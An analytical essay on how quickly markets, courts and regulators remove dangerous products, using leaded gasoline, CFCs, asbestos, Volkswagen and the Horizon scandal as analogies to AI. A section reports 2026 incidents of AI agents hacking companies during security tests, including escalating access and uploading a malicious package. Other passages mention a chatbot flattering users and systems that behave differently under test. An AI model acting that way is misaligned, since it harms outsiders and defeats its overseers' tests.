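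Sixteen years later, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) retested the fall in illness in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, using more hospital data and adding records of illnesses that doctors must report. Their results did not support the finding that grading reduced illness. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had raised hospital admissions in Southern California before grading began, so admissions would have fallen anyway. Ho and colleagues found the same apparent effect in other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading.

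Ho and colleagues questioned the health benefit of restaurant grades, but they did not dispute that diners changed where they spent their money. There is still good evidence that buyers respond to a simple grade, much as participants did in Erlei and colleagues' experiment when they could see each AI system's accuracy. It is much less clear that this response made anyone safer, since a restaurant can earn an A by fixing only what inspectors check. Diners also needed a county government to carry out the inspections.

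### What the fast cases have in common

Buyers have helped to remove products quickly mostly when the harm came soon after use, people could see it and trace it to the product, and the buyers bore at least some of it. The Comet fits this pattern because an airline could lose the aircraft, its crew and its passengers in a few seconds, and nobody could overlook the loss. Tracing the cause took longer, but two similar break-ups within three months were enough to stop the flights.

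Cruise fits the pattern, except that the injured woman was not a customer. Passengers who had enjoyed their own rides had little selfish reason to stop riding, and a regulator acted instead. Giving up the product was also fairly easy in both cases, since airlines still had propeller aircraft and people in San Francisco could take another taxi.

A coding agent that deletes its customer's files has all these features. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days in 2025 after users noticed how much it flattered them. Software has an advantage over most products because every copy of a model has the same fault, so one failure is evidence about all of them, and the developer can often correct them together. But a security hole that harms outsiders causes the buyer no loss, and the harm from a hidden shortcut can be slow to appear and hard to trace.

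### Products that leave no record

The Comet and Cruise show how quickly a dangerous product can be removed, but not how often this happens, because they are well known partly for failing so dramatically. The record also omits dangerous products that companies abandoned before selling them, perhaps for fear of losing customers, which makes markets look worse than they are.

Suppose companies think up 1,000 dangerous products and drop 900 before sale. Of the other 100, 80 are off the market within a year and 20 stay on sale for 40 years. A historian who sees only products that went on sale will conclude that 20 percent of dangerous products persist, when the true share is 2 percent. Yet the 20 that persist have a combined 800 years on the market, compared with at most 80 years for the other 80, so they could easily do most of the damage. Products whose harm nobody ever discovers are also missing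 from the record, which makes markets look better at removing dangerous products than they are.

A fairer method is to follow every product that went on sale in some period. *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (Lasser, Allen and colleagues, 2002) does this for 548 drugs that American regulators approved between 1975 and 1999. Companies withdrew 16 of them for safety reasons, half of those within two years of introduction. Another 40 stayed on sale but acquired the most serious type of safety warning. A new drug had an estimated 20 percent chance of being withdrawn or acquiring such a warning over 25 years.

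These drugs had already passed clinical trials, and patients mostly relied on doctors and regulators to spot the danger, so we can infer little from the figures about what buyers would do on their own. A similar list for AI would also need to include models that developers trained but decided not to release, and developers seldom describe those models publicly.

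## What happens when the harm falls on people other than the buyer?

A fully informed buyer may still choose a product that harms other people. Suppose each of a city's million residents drives and burns 600 gallons of gasoline a year. Leaded gasoline costs 2 cents a gallon less than unleaded, but each gallon of leaded does 20 cents' worth of damage to health, spread evenly over the city. A driver who buys leaded saves $12 a year and causes $120 of damage, of which about a hundredth of a cent falls on that driver. If everyone buys leaded, each person saves $12 and suffers $120 of damage. They would all be better off if nobody bought it, but each driver is better off buying it whatever the others do.

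Concern for other people might change these drivers' minds. If a driver counts a dollar of harm to strangers as equal to w dollars out of their own pocket, they will switch to unleaded when

w > saving / harm to others = 12 / 120 = 0.1

Someone who cares about strangers only a tenth as much as about themselves is on the borderline between buying the harmful product and the harmless one. The filtering argument could therefore still hold when a product harms third parties, if the harmless version costs only slightly more and buyers care a little about strangers. Drivers faced roughly this choice between leaded and unleaded gasoline in 1970, almost fifty years after leaded gasoline went on sale.

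### How lead got into gasoline

Knock, which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment, limited the power of early car engines. In December 1921 a General Motors team under Thomas Midgley found that a little tetraethyl lead prevented it. According to *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005), a penny's worth treated a gallon, and motorists liked the extra power. Gasoline containing 10 to 20 percent ethyl alcohol worked just as well, and drivers in about two dozen other industrial countries already used such blends. But General Motors expected to earn more from lead. Midgley calculated in 1923 that the company could capture a fifth of the gasoline market and make 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year.

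Scientists warned about the lead additive before it went on sale. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) recounts that in October 1922 a chemistry professor wrote to the US Public Health Service about "a serious menace to the public health" and predicted that lead dust would hang over busy streets. When the surgeon general asked about the danger, Midgley replied that the companies had considered it seriously but had no experimental data. Filling stations began selling leaded gasoline in February 1923.

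The first known victims were workers who made the additive. In late October 1924, men at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate and became violent. At least five of the 49 workers died, and another 35 had severe symptoms. At a DuPont plant in the same state, so many workers had snatched at imaginary insects that their colleagues called it the House of the Butterflies. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded gasoline, and New York City kept its ban for more than three years. In May 1925 the Ethyl Corporation, which the companies had set up to sell the product, suspended sales.

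Sales resumed the next year, partly because the companies had a large say in the research. General Motors was paying the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. By June 1924 its contract entitled it to comment on the bureau's manuscripts before publication, and two months later Ethyl also obtained a right of approval. Bureau staff avoided the word "lead" in their letters to each other, in case a newspaper got hold of the letters. The bureau released its findings the day after the fifth Bayway death and called the danger to the public remote. Alice Hamilton, a leading authority on industrial poisons, objected that the experimenters had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up.

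The companies also insisted that they had no alternative. Midgley told a meeting of chemists in April 1925 that tetraethyl lead was the only material available, although he had privately called alcohol "the fuel of the future". An Ethyl representative called the additive an "apparent gift of God" at a government conference that May, but a few months later he wrote to a colleague that blends containing benzene matched or beat leaded gasoline.

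After the conference, the surgeon general appointed a committee of university scientists, who had seven months to reach a decision. They examined 252 men, including drivers and garage workers, and found "no good grounds" for a ban. They also warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease, and urged Congress to fund further studies. Congress did not, so the industry funded them. The physiologist Yandell Henderson had predicted at the conference that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline "before the public and the government awaken to the situation".

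### Patterson's measurements

Robert Kehoe dominated research on lead for the next forty years. He was Ethyl's medical director and also ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. He taught that the human body naturally contains lead and can cope with it, and that adults show no ill effects below 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. Tobacco companies later used similar methods to prolong doubt about their product's harm.

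Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, did the most to undermine Kehoe's theory. He was trying to work out the age of the Earth from the lead in meteorites, but his samples kept picking up lead from the air, the water and even his own hair. Once he had learned to keep it out, he realised that earlier researchers had mistaken modern contamination for the natural level. The lead levels Kehoe considered normal were common only because everyone had been breathing in lead.

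In a 1965 paper, Patterson concluded that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. Kehoe, who reviewed the paper for the journal, thought it was badly wrong and should be printed so that others could demolish it. Patterson lost his research funding, and oil executives who advised his university pressed his dean to dismiss him. Arctic ice and deep-sea sediment later confirmed his measurements.

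Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, say that refiners used lead partly because people did not know it was dangerous. This was largely true of most drivers before 1965, but not of the companies. A 1927 Ethyl advertisement listed the fuel's advantages without mentioning lead. The long use of leaded gasoline up to the 1960s is therefore as much an example of hidden harm as of externalities.

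### What drivers did when they had a choice

In 1970, with pollution a prominent public issue, most big American refiners brought out gasoline with little or no lead, which cost 1 to 3 cents a gallon more. Newsweek Feature Service's *Cleaner Air Unleaded petrol in America* (1970) quotes a Los Angeles station owner who thought it was "probably evaporating faster than it's selling". A year or so later, Time magazine reported that the new fuels made up little more than 3 percent of gasoline sales. President Nixon had proposed a tax on lead that would have added about 2.3 cents to a gallon of leaded fuel, enough to wipe out most of the saving from buying it. A White House official explained that people polluted because it was cheaper, not because they were evil.

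Nearly all drivers bought leaded fuel, even though the price difference was small and they had heard a great deal about pollution. This is imperfect evidence of how much they cared about harming others, because some doubted that the new fuel would run their cars as well or do much for the air, and lead's effects on health were still much disputed.

Some drivers kept buying leaded fuel even when the law and their own cars required unleaded. New cars from 1975 needed unleaded fuel, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made carmakers fit them with filler pipes too narrow for a leaded nozzle. An EPA survey of 4,426 vehicles found that 14 percent of them were running on leaded fuel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation: Smog Control Abuse Cited* (1985). The true rate is uncertain. *Vehicle Misfueling in California* reports that observers at filling stations saw only about 2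 percent of drivers use the wrong fuel, but drivers who had altered their filler pipes may well have avoided being watched. Price was among the main reasons drivers gave for using leaded fuel.

Leaded fuel also raised these drivers' own repair bills by corroding exhausts and fouling spark plugs. The EPA estimated that removing nearly all the lead would save motorists 0.17 cents a mile in maintenance, or about 2.5 cents a gallon for a car that travels 15 miles on a gallon. But unleaded cost about 7 cents a gallon more at the pump, so even a driver who knew about the repairs could still save money with leaded. The EPA thought production costs differed by less than 2 cents a gallon and that marketing explained most of the remaining price gap. If pump prices had differed only by the production cost, drivers would have saved money by choosing unleaded.

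### Catalytic converters and the law

Leaded gasoline began to disappear because it damaged another product, the catalytic converter, which uses platinum to clean exhaust gases. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut three pollutants, which did not include lead, by 90 percent. General Motors judged that the converter was the best way to comply, but lead ruins the platinum. GM had introduced leaded gasoline, but it had sold its share of Ethyl, which made the lead additive, in 1962, and it now needed to get rid of the fuel. The EPA ordered larger filling stations, about half of the country's 220,000, to offer unleaded from July 1974, according to Time's *Fuel*.

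Rules to protect public health took longer. Hanson and Bridbord recall in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* that the EPA gave them much of the early work mainly because nobody else was free to do it. Both were recent recruits, and one had come straight from graduate school. Ethyl sued, and in 1974 a panel of judges threw out the rules as "arbitrary and capricious". The full court reinstated them in 1976 and held that the agency could act as a precaution, without first proving actual harm. The limits on refineries took effect in October 1979.

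In the early 1980s the Reagan administration considered relaxing the limits on lead in fuel. It changed course because of new evidence of harm to children and because some large refiners wanted to keep the limits. These refiners had already paid for equipment to make unleaded fuel, and strict limits would hurt rivals who had not. In 1985 the EPA cut the permitted amount of lead by more than 90 percent within a year. Leaded fuel still made up about 45 percent of sales at the time, according to Time's *Regulations*. Congress's ban on leaded fuel for road vehicles took effect in 1996.

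Newell and Rogers cite an estimate that the limits on refineries accounted for 36 percent of the fall in lead between 1979 and 1988. Most of the rest came from drivers replacing old cars with new ones that needed unleaded gasoline. Drivers chose to buy those cars, but the law kept new models that used leaded gasoline off the market.

Europe banned most leaded gasoline in 2000. The United Nations Environment Programme then led a campaign to persuade the remaining countries to ban it too, and Algeria, the last of them, stopped selling it for cars in July 2021. Many small aircraft still burn leaded gasoline.

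### What the delay cost

At its peak, leaded gasoline raised the lead in airborne particles to between 100 and 2,600 times the expected natural level, according to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*. When unleaded pumps were starting to appear across the United States, the average child under six had 16.5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. By 1996 the average was 3.6. Lead in paint and food cans also contributed, but the level fell in many countries as each phased out leaded gasoline.

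American health officials now recommend following up any child whose blood lead level is above 3.5 micrograms per deciliter, and the average child of the mid-1970s would have had nearly five times that level. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* gives an estimate by McFarland and colleagues that leaded gasoline lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of about 824 million points, or two to three points each. Nobody would notice a loss of that size in one child, and no parent could trace it to a particular car.

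The EPA expected its final cut to lead in gasoline to cost refiners $608 million in 1986. It valued the benefits at well over ten times as much, most of them from lower blood pressure in middle-aged men. The savings on maintenance and fuel alone, about $1.1 billion, would have covered the cost.

### CFCs

Midgley also led the team that developed CFCs for refrigerators. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a 2022 review, treats leaded gasoline and CFCs as the same mistake of adopting a promising technology without regard for its consequences. But buyers responded to the two products very differently.

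In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields people from ultraviolet light. American demand for aerosol sprays then fell by more than half, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*. In 1975 the manufacturer SC Johnson announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. The United States did not ban most CFC aerosols until 1978.

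The formula for the gasoline buyers helps explain the difference. Shoppers could switch to a roll-on deodorant or a pump spray at little or no extra cost, so they saved almost nothing by staying with CFCs, and even a faint concern for strangers was enough to make them switch. They also didn't have to worry, as gasoline buyers did, that switching might damage an engine.

But manufacturers also used CFCs in refrigerators, car air conditioners and foam, and to clean electronics. Unlike aerosols, these uses had no cheap substitute, and few buyers knew which products involved CFCs. Growth in these uses brought world production back close to its earlier peak by the late 1980s, even though buyers' concern had reduced the use of CFCs in aerosols.

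DuPont, the largest CFC producer, spent years opposing regulation. In 1986, a year after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, it came out in favour of international limits, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. People still disagree about how much the company was moved by science and how much by business interests. DuPont was working on substitutes, which cost more than CFCs and would not sell widely while competitors could still offer CFCs. A treaty that bound everyone solved that problem. An AI developer that has already incurred an alignment tax could have the same motive for supporting regulation, as the large refiners did with lead.

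| | Leaded gasoline | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| First credible evidence of harm | 1924 (workers); 1965 (the public) | 1974 |
| General recognition | 1970s | 1985–1987 |
| End of general use | 1996 in the United States; 2021 worldwide | 1996 in rich countries; 2010 elsewhere |
| Who ended it | Governments, after carmakers needed unleaded fuel | Governments, through the 1987 Montreal Protocol |
| Persistence | 31 to 97 years | 22 to 36 years |

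### AI systems that broke into other companies

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers. It got in through a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's data-processing software, gave itself wider access, and moved through the internal network. It took tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. Hugging Face could not at first tell which model was behind the attack. OpenAI then disclosed that it came from its own models, which it had been testing with deliberately reduced safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). They included GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model".

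Other developers had similar accidents. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of them uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide the behaviour. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

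Buyers could not have prevented the harm done by a model that was not yet for sale. At most, the fear of losing customers later could have made developers more careful. In these cases the harm came from security tests, which developers run partly to find out whether a model is too dangerous to release.

OpenAI's customers also lost nothing when its models attacked Hugging Face. Some may even have been impressed, because the attack showed that the models are very good at finding security holes, and some companies want an agent to do that on their own networks.

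### Did customers leave?

Most or all of the apparent fall in OpenAI's revenue in late 2026 reflected accounting rather than lost customers. News outlets widely reported in September that its annualized revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, was $70 billion. By the end of November the figure was about $50 billion. Axios reported in October that the higher number had counted sales through partners in full.

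Growth did slow, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Annualized revenue reportedly barely changed in October and November, though the company says it is growing rapidly. But OpenAI took in $10 billion between July and September, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). If the attack on Hugging Face had driven customers away, one would expect signs of it in the summer, when the story was new.

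The later slowdown has more likely causes. Anthropic and Google had strong competing models on sale by the autumn. OpenAI's own prices were also falling fast. In November its GPT-6.2 Sol matched the benchmark score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15 percent of the cost per task, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. At lower prices, a customer who stays and does the same amount of work brings in less revenue.

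Some customers may still have left over the incident, since total revenue doesn't show why any one of them stayed or went. For example, a security-minded bank may have cancelled while a thousand start-ups signed up. Unhappy customers also had few obvious alternatives, because Anthropic, Google and Meta had all had break-ins of their own. Klein and Leffler warned about this kind of shared bad reputation.

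### Deploying AI that people believe is dangerous

Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) that people can have reason to buy an AI system even if they believe such systems endanger all of humanity, themselves included. She imagines someone who can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. This person believes that AI systems like the lawyer have bad motives and are slowly taking resources and power away from humanity, and is troubled by this. But hiring the AI lawyer would save them $9,900, and one more client would make very little difference to the danger.

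Her other example is a person who must decide whether to deploy the largest AI model yet or try to stop the project. They put the chance that this model is the catastrophic one at 1 percent. In symbols, they will go ahead if

B > Δp × V

where B is what they personally gain, Δp is how much their decision raises the chance of catastrophe, and V is how much they value humanity's future. Suppose stopping would cost them their career, and they value humanity's future at ten careers. Going ahead then has an expected cost of 0.01 × 10, or a tenth of a career, so they deploy. They would have to value the future at more than a hundred careers to stop. If they also think it equally likely that a rival will deploy the same thing anyway, Δp halves and the threshold rises to two hundred.

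Grace's examples are invented, and she claims only that knowledge of the danger would not *reliably* stop people. The experience with unleaded gasoline in 1970 supports her claim about buyers, who would not pay 3 cents a gallon for cleaner air. Yet that December, under strong public pressure, Congress passed the Clean Air Act, which cost the same people far more. A law binds everybody, so a voter who supports it benefits from other people's restraint, while a shopper benefits only from their own. This is a good reason to expect more from politics than from purchases if the public comes to believe that AI is dangerous. But a national law does not bind other countries, and drivers in Algeria could still buy leaded gasoline 25 years after the American ban.

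### Making the seller pay

Courts offer another way to deal with an externality. If an AI developer had to pay for all the harm its systems did to outsiders, it would raise its prices to match or make the systems safer, and buyers would feel the cost without having to care about anyone. In practice a developer expects to pay only

q × min(H, A)

where H is the harm, q is the chance that the victims trace it to the developer and win, and A is the most that the developer is able to pay. Recall the developer that could save $2 million a year by skimping on alignment. If the resulting fault does $10 million of harm to outsiders and victims win one time in ten, the developer expects to pay $1 million, and the shortcut is still profitable. It stops being profitable only when q exceeds 20 percent. For a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, the excess makes no difference to its calculations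 at all.

For leaded gasoline, q was close to zero because no child could show whose exhaust had done the damage. For the attack on Hugging Face, q would be high, because Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and OpenAI identified its own models. For a shopper whose card details leak through a security hole in AI-written code, q would be closer to its value for leaded gasoline.

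Some scholars doubt that liability is worth its cost. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argue that, for widely sold products, market forces and regulation already give companies strong reasons to be careful. They cite studies of small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine in which lawsuits had little visible effect on safety. They add that it takes more than a dollar in legal expenses to get a dollar to a victim. John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) that this evidence is much too weak to support the conclusion. They also think that a person wronged by a company is entitled to hold it to account, whether or not the lawsuit makes anyone safer.

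Polinsky and Shavell's argument does not fit AI that harms outsiders well, whether or not it holds for cars. The market pressure they describe comes from customers who stop buying products that hurt consumers, and outsiders are not customers. Regulators also have decades of experience with cars and vaccines but very little with AI agents.

People harmed by AI systems that others chose to use have begun to sue. In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had agreed with his paranoid beliefs about her. If that is true, the system flattered its user and his mother suffered the harm. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued the maker of screening software that employers had bought, and in 2025 a federal judge let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants too. Outsiders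 have won large sums when they could prove what a company had done. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books, or about $3,000 per book. But that dispute was about how the company obtained its training data, which left clear evidence, and not about how its models behave.

Insurance could make businesses pay now for the risk of future harm, because insurers charge riskier customers more. But the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. In January 2026, Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. These exclusions may encourage a shop to choose a safer coding assistant, because it would have to pay for an AI-made security hole itself. If it cannot afford to pay, however,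 its customers may get nothing.

The European Union has gone further towards making sellers liable. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers pay for harm from a defect even if they were not careless. Bystanders can claim as well as buyers. If the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its effects, a court can presume them. This should raise q considerably for people with physical injuries, psychological harm or damaged belongings. The directive covers only products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

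The directive would not have helped Hugging Face in any case. Only individuals can claim under it, not companies, and a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that it never put the product on the market, as the developer of a pre-release model could.

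## How long can a product's harm stay hidden from its buyers?

Buyers have a good reason to reject a product that would harm them, but only once they know about the harm. Asbestos made people ill so long after they breathed it in that few of them connected the two. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to run cleanly in official tests but not on the road. The British Post Office blamed the faults of its accounting software on the people who had to use it.

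### Asbestos

Manufacturers used asbestos, a cheap and strong mineral fibre that does not burn, in insulation, roofing, cement pipes and brakes. People who breathe in the fibres can develop asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs that usually takes ten years or more to appear. Lung cancer typically appears 15 to 35 years after first exposure. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen, often takes 30 to 50 years.

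Warnings about asbestos date back to at least 1898, when Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, described the sharp, glass-like particles in its dust and the harm they did to workers. A year later Montague Murray, a London doctor, saw a patient who had worked in an asbestos factory for 14 years and was the last survivor of ten people from his workroom. Murray told a government committee about the case in 1906, but he believed that factories had since got the dust under control. In 1930 Edward Merewether and Charles Price, who had examined 363 asbestos workers for the British government, reported that about a quarter had asbestosis, including about four in five of those with at least 20 years in the industry. Britain introduced dust rules for factories the next year, but they did little for the builders and shipyard workers who handled the finished product.

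Evidence linking asbestos to cancer took longer to emerge. In 1955 Richard Doll found that men who had worked for 20 years or more in the dusty parts of an asbestos factory died of lung cancer at about ten times the expected rate. In 1960 Christopher Wagner and colleagues described 33 cases of mesothelioma in South Africa, nearly all in people who had lived or worked near asbestos mines, including some who had lived there only as children.

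A long delay hides most of the harm while use is growing. If the harm takes L years to appear and use doubles every T years, the cases that doctors see today come from a time when use was only a fraction of its present level:

visible fraction = 2^(−L/T)

World production of asbestos doubled roughly every 14 years between 1950 and its peak in 1977. With a delay of 30 years between exposure and disease, doctors were seeing the effects of a level of use less than a quarter of the current one. If use of AI systems doubled every year, a fault that took only two years to show would be hidden to about the same degree, because faster growth makes up for the shorter delay.

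Delay also weakens the seller's incentive to be careful. The AI developer in the earlier numerical example would treat a dollar of compensation to be paid in 35 years as a cost of only 2.5 cents today.

American use of asbestos fell from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to less than 50,000 in 1990, although the country had no general ban. Some buyers were rejecting a dangerous product, but lawsuits and workplace rules gave them much of their reason to do so. In 1973 a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against manufacturers that had failed to warn insulation workers. Johns-Manville, the largest American producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 with about 16,500 lawsuits against it. By then most of the victims had breathed the dust, and the trust that took over the company's debts has paid claimants only a small part of what their claims are worth.

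Iceland banned most uses of asbestos in 1983. Britain banned the blue and brown types in 1985 and the white type in 1999, and the European Union required its remaining members to ban white asbestos by 2005. The United States did not ban white asbestos, the only type it still imported, until 2024, and it gave some factories up to 12 years to comply. Russia, Kazakhstan and China still mine asbestos, and the world produces more than a million tonnes a year. Mesothelioma, a cancer usually caused by asbestos, was still killing more than 2,000 people a year in Britain in the early 2020s, two decades after the ban there.

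### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Diesel engines give off nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. Official laboratories used to measure these emissions by running a car on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software monitored the car's speed, the position of the steering wheel, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When the pattern matched a test, the software switched the emission controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars gave off up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as American law allowed.

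Volkswagen admitted in a 2017 plea agreement that its engineers began designing the software in about 2006, when they realised they could not meet new American emissions limits with an engine that customers would want. Running the emissions controls all the time would have used more fuel and worn out parts of the exhaust system. In 2012 some cars began to break down, and engineers suspected the software was leaving them in test mode on ordinary roads. They made it better at recognising a test, partly by adding the check on the steering wheel. By September 2015 Volkswagen had sold about 11 million cars with cheating software worldwide, including about 590,000 in the United States, where sales had begun in 2008.

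Researchers exposed the cheating by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, wanted to show European governments that diesel cars could be clean, and expected tests of American models to prove it. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who in 2013 drove three cars with portable measuring equipment on board. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly complied. Yet both Volkswagens passed when California's regulator tested them on rollers.

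The engineers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update that did not solve the problem. Regulators kept testing and would not approve the 2016 models without an explanation. The company confessed to the regulators on 3 September 2015, and the public found out two weeks later.

An ordinary owner could not have discovered any of this. Nitrogen oxides are invisible at these levels, the car drove well, and its official test results were excellent. Most of the harm also fell on other people. Steven Barrett and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the excess emissions would cause about 59 early deaths in the United States, none of which anyone could trace to a particular car. Buyers who rely on test results face the same difficulty with AI systems that behave differently when they detect a test.

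Rival carmakers had the equipment to test a Volkswagen on the road, and apparently a strong incentive to do so, but a university, not a rival, published the evidence. The rivals may have been worried about their own diesels. When European governments ran road tests after the scandal, they found that many other companies' cars also exceeded emissions limits by a wide margin. The filtering argument depends on rivals exposing each other's faults, but they may be reluctant to expose faults they share.

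Volkswagen survived exposure, though it paid tens of billions of dollars in fines, repairs and compensation, and in 2016 it sold more vehicles than any other carmaker. An American court settlement required it to buy back or repair 85 percent of the affected cars with two-litre engines by June 2019.

### The Post Office's Horizon software

In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches. Their contracts made them responsible for losses they caused through carelessness or error, but in practice the Post Office treated almost any shortfall Horizon reported as the subpostmaster's debt.

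Faults in the system created some of the apparent shortfalls. One fault could freeze the screen while a subpostmaster was recording a cash delivery, and each further press of the Enter key recorded the delivery again. In 2015 the system counted an £8,000 delivery four times for a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, so she appeared to be £24,000 short. Other faults duplicated or lost transfers within a branch. Fujitsu staff could also change a branch's accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years.

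The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that courts wrongly convicted around 1,000 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015. Many others used their savings to pay the supposed shortfalls in their branch accounts. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence otherwise, and subpostmasters had little access to the records that might have provided it. Post Office helpline staff told some callers that nobody else was having trouble.

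The Post Office had chosen and paid for Horizon, but it did not suffer from the faults. When the software invented a loss, the Post Office could collect the money from a subpostmaster, so the fault could look like income. An honest investigation would have cast doubt on its past prosecutions. The subpostmasters had good reason to want different software, but they could get it only by giving up their branches, in which many had invested their savings. An employer that made its staff use an AI assistant and held them responsible for its mistakes would be in a similar position to the Post Office.

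Evidence against Horizon emerged early. By the start of 2004, Jason Coyne, an independent computer expert in a court case, had examined about 90 calls for help from one branch and concluded that system failures had certainly caused 63 of them. The Post Office settled the case and kept prosecuting. Computer Weekly, a trade magazine, published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009, and Alan Bates, who had lost his own branch, organised a campaign. In 2013 Second Sight, forensic accountants hired by the Post Office, reported that software defects had affected 76 branches.

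Bates and 554 others sued the Post Office, and in December 2019 a judge found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions in 2024, a few months after a television drama caused a public outcry.

The Post Office inquiry, led by Sir Wyn Williams, published its first volume in July 2025. Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had "disastrous impact on victims"* quotes his finding that Post Office employees, including senior ones, "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors. Williams also found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them. According to Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*, 9,100 people have received more than £1.2 billion in compensation. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed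 yet again* gave September 2026 as the earliest possible date for the volumes on who knew what, and when, and said that police were waiting for the report before recommending charges.

| | Asbestos | Volkswagen diesels | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First credible evidence of harm | 1906 | May 2014 | Early 2004 |
| General recognition | 1930 (asbestosis); 1960s (cancer) | September 2015 | December 2019 |
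| End of use | 1999 in Britain; continues elsewhere | Sales stopped in September 2015; most American cars bought back or repaired by 2019 | Prosecutions stopped by about 2015; a later version was still running in 2025 |
| Who ended it | Governments, after lawsuits had cut demand in some countries | American regulators, after university road tests | Subpostmasters, journalists and the courts ended the prosecutions |
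| Persistence | 93 years in Britain | 16 months on sale, about 5 years in use | More than 20 years |

Volkswagen had been selling the cars in the United States for nearly six years before road tests produced numbers that anyone could check, and its short persistence doesn't include those years. After the tests, regulators needed only 16 months to stop the sales. Horizon lasted much longer after the first good evidence, because each subpostmaster had to fight an organisation that held most of the records.

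### A market in a laboratory

Famous scandals involve only sellers who cheated, but in a laboratory market the experimenter sees every transaction, including those where the seller could have cheated and did not. The best-known example is the credence-goods experiment by Dulleck and colleagues, in which only the seller knew whether a buyer's problem was minor or serious.

Students played in groups of four sellers and four buyers for 16 rounds. In each round, a buyer's problem was equally likely to be minor or major. The cheap treatment fixed only minor problems and cost the seller 2 points, while the expensive one fixed both kinds and cost 6. Sellers posted a price for each treatment before buyers decided whether to trade. A buyer whose problem was solved received 10 points minus the price. Anyone who did not trade got 1.6 points.

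The most common prices in the basic version of the game were 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. If the seller was honest, these prices gave each side an average of 3 points:

buyer: ½(10 − 6) + ½(10 − 8) = 3

seller: ½(6 − 2) + ½(8 − 6) = 3

But a dishonest seller could always supply the cheap treatment and charge 8 for it, making 6 points every time. The buyer would then lose 3 points on average, and would have done better to stay at home:

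buyer: ½(10 − 8) + ½(0 − 8) = −3

Buyers with a serious problem found out at once that the treatment had failed, but those with a minor problem were satisfied and could not tell an honest seller from one who cheated everybody.

The experimenters added reputation, competition, liability and verifiability to some markets and not others. Verifiability meant that sellers had to charge for the treatment they had supplied. In markets without competition, the experimenters assigned each buyer a seller. For each combination, the table gives the share of serious problems that sellers undertreated by supplying the cheap treatment. It also gives efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that participants achieved.

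| | No rule | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned, anonymous seller | 53% undertreated, 18% efficient | 60%, 16% | 0%, 84% |
| Reputation | 56%, 27% | 38%, 30% | 0%, 72% |
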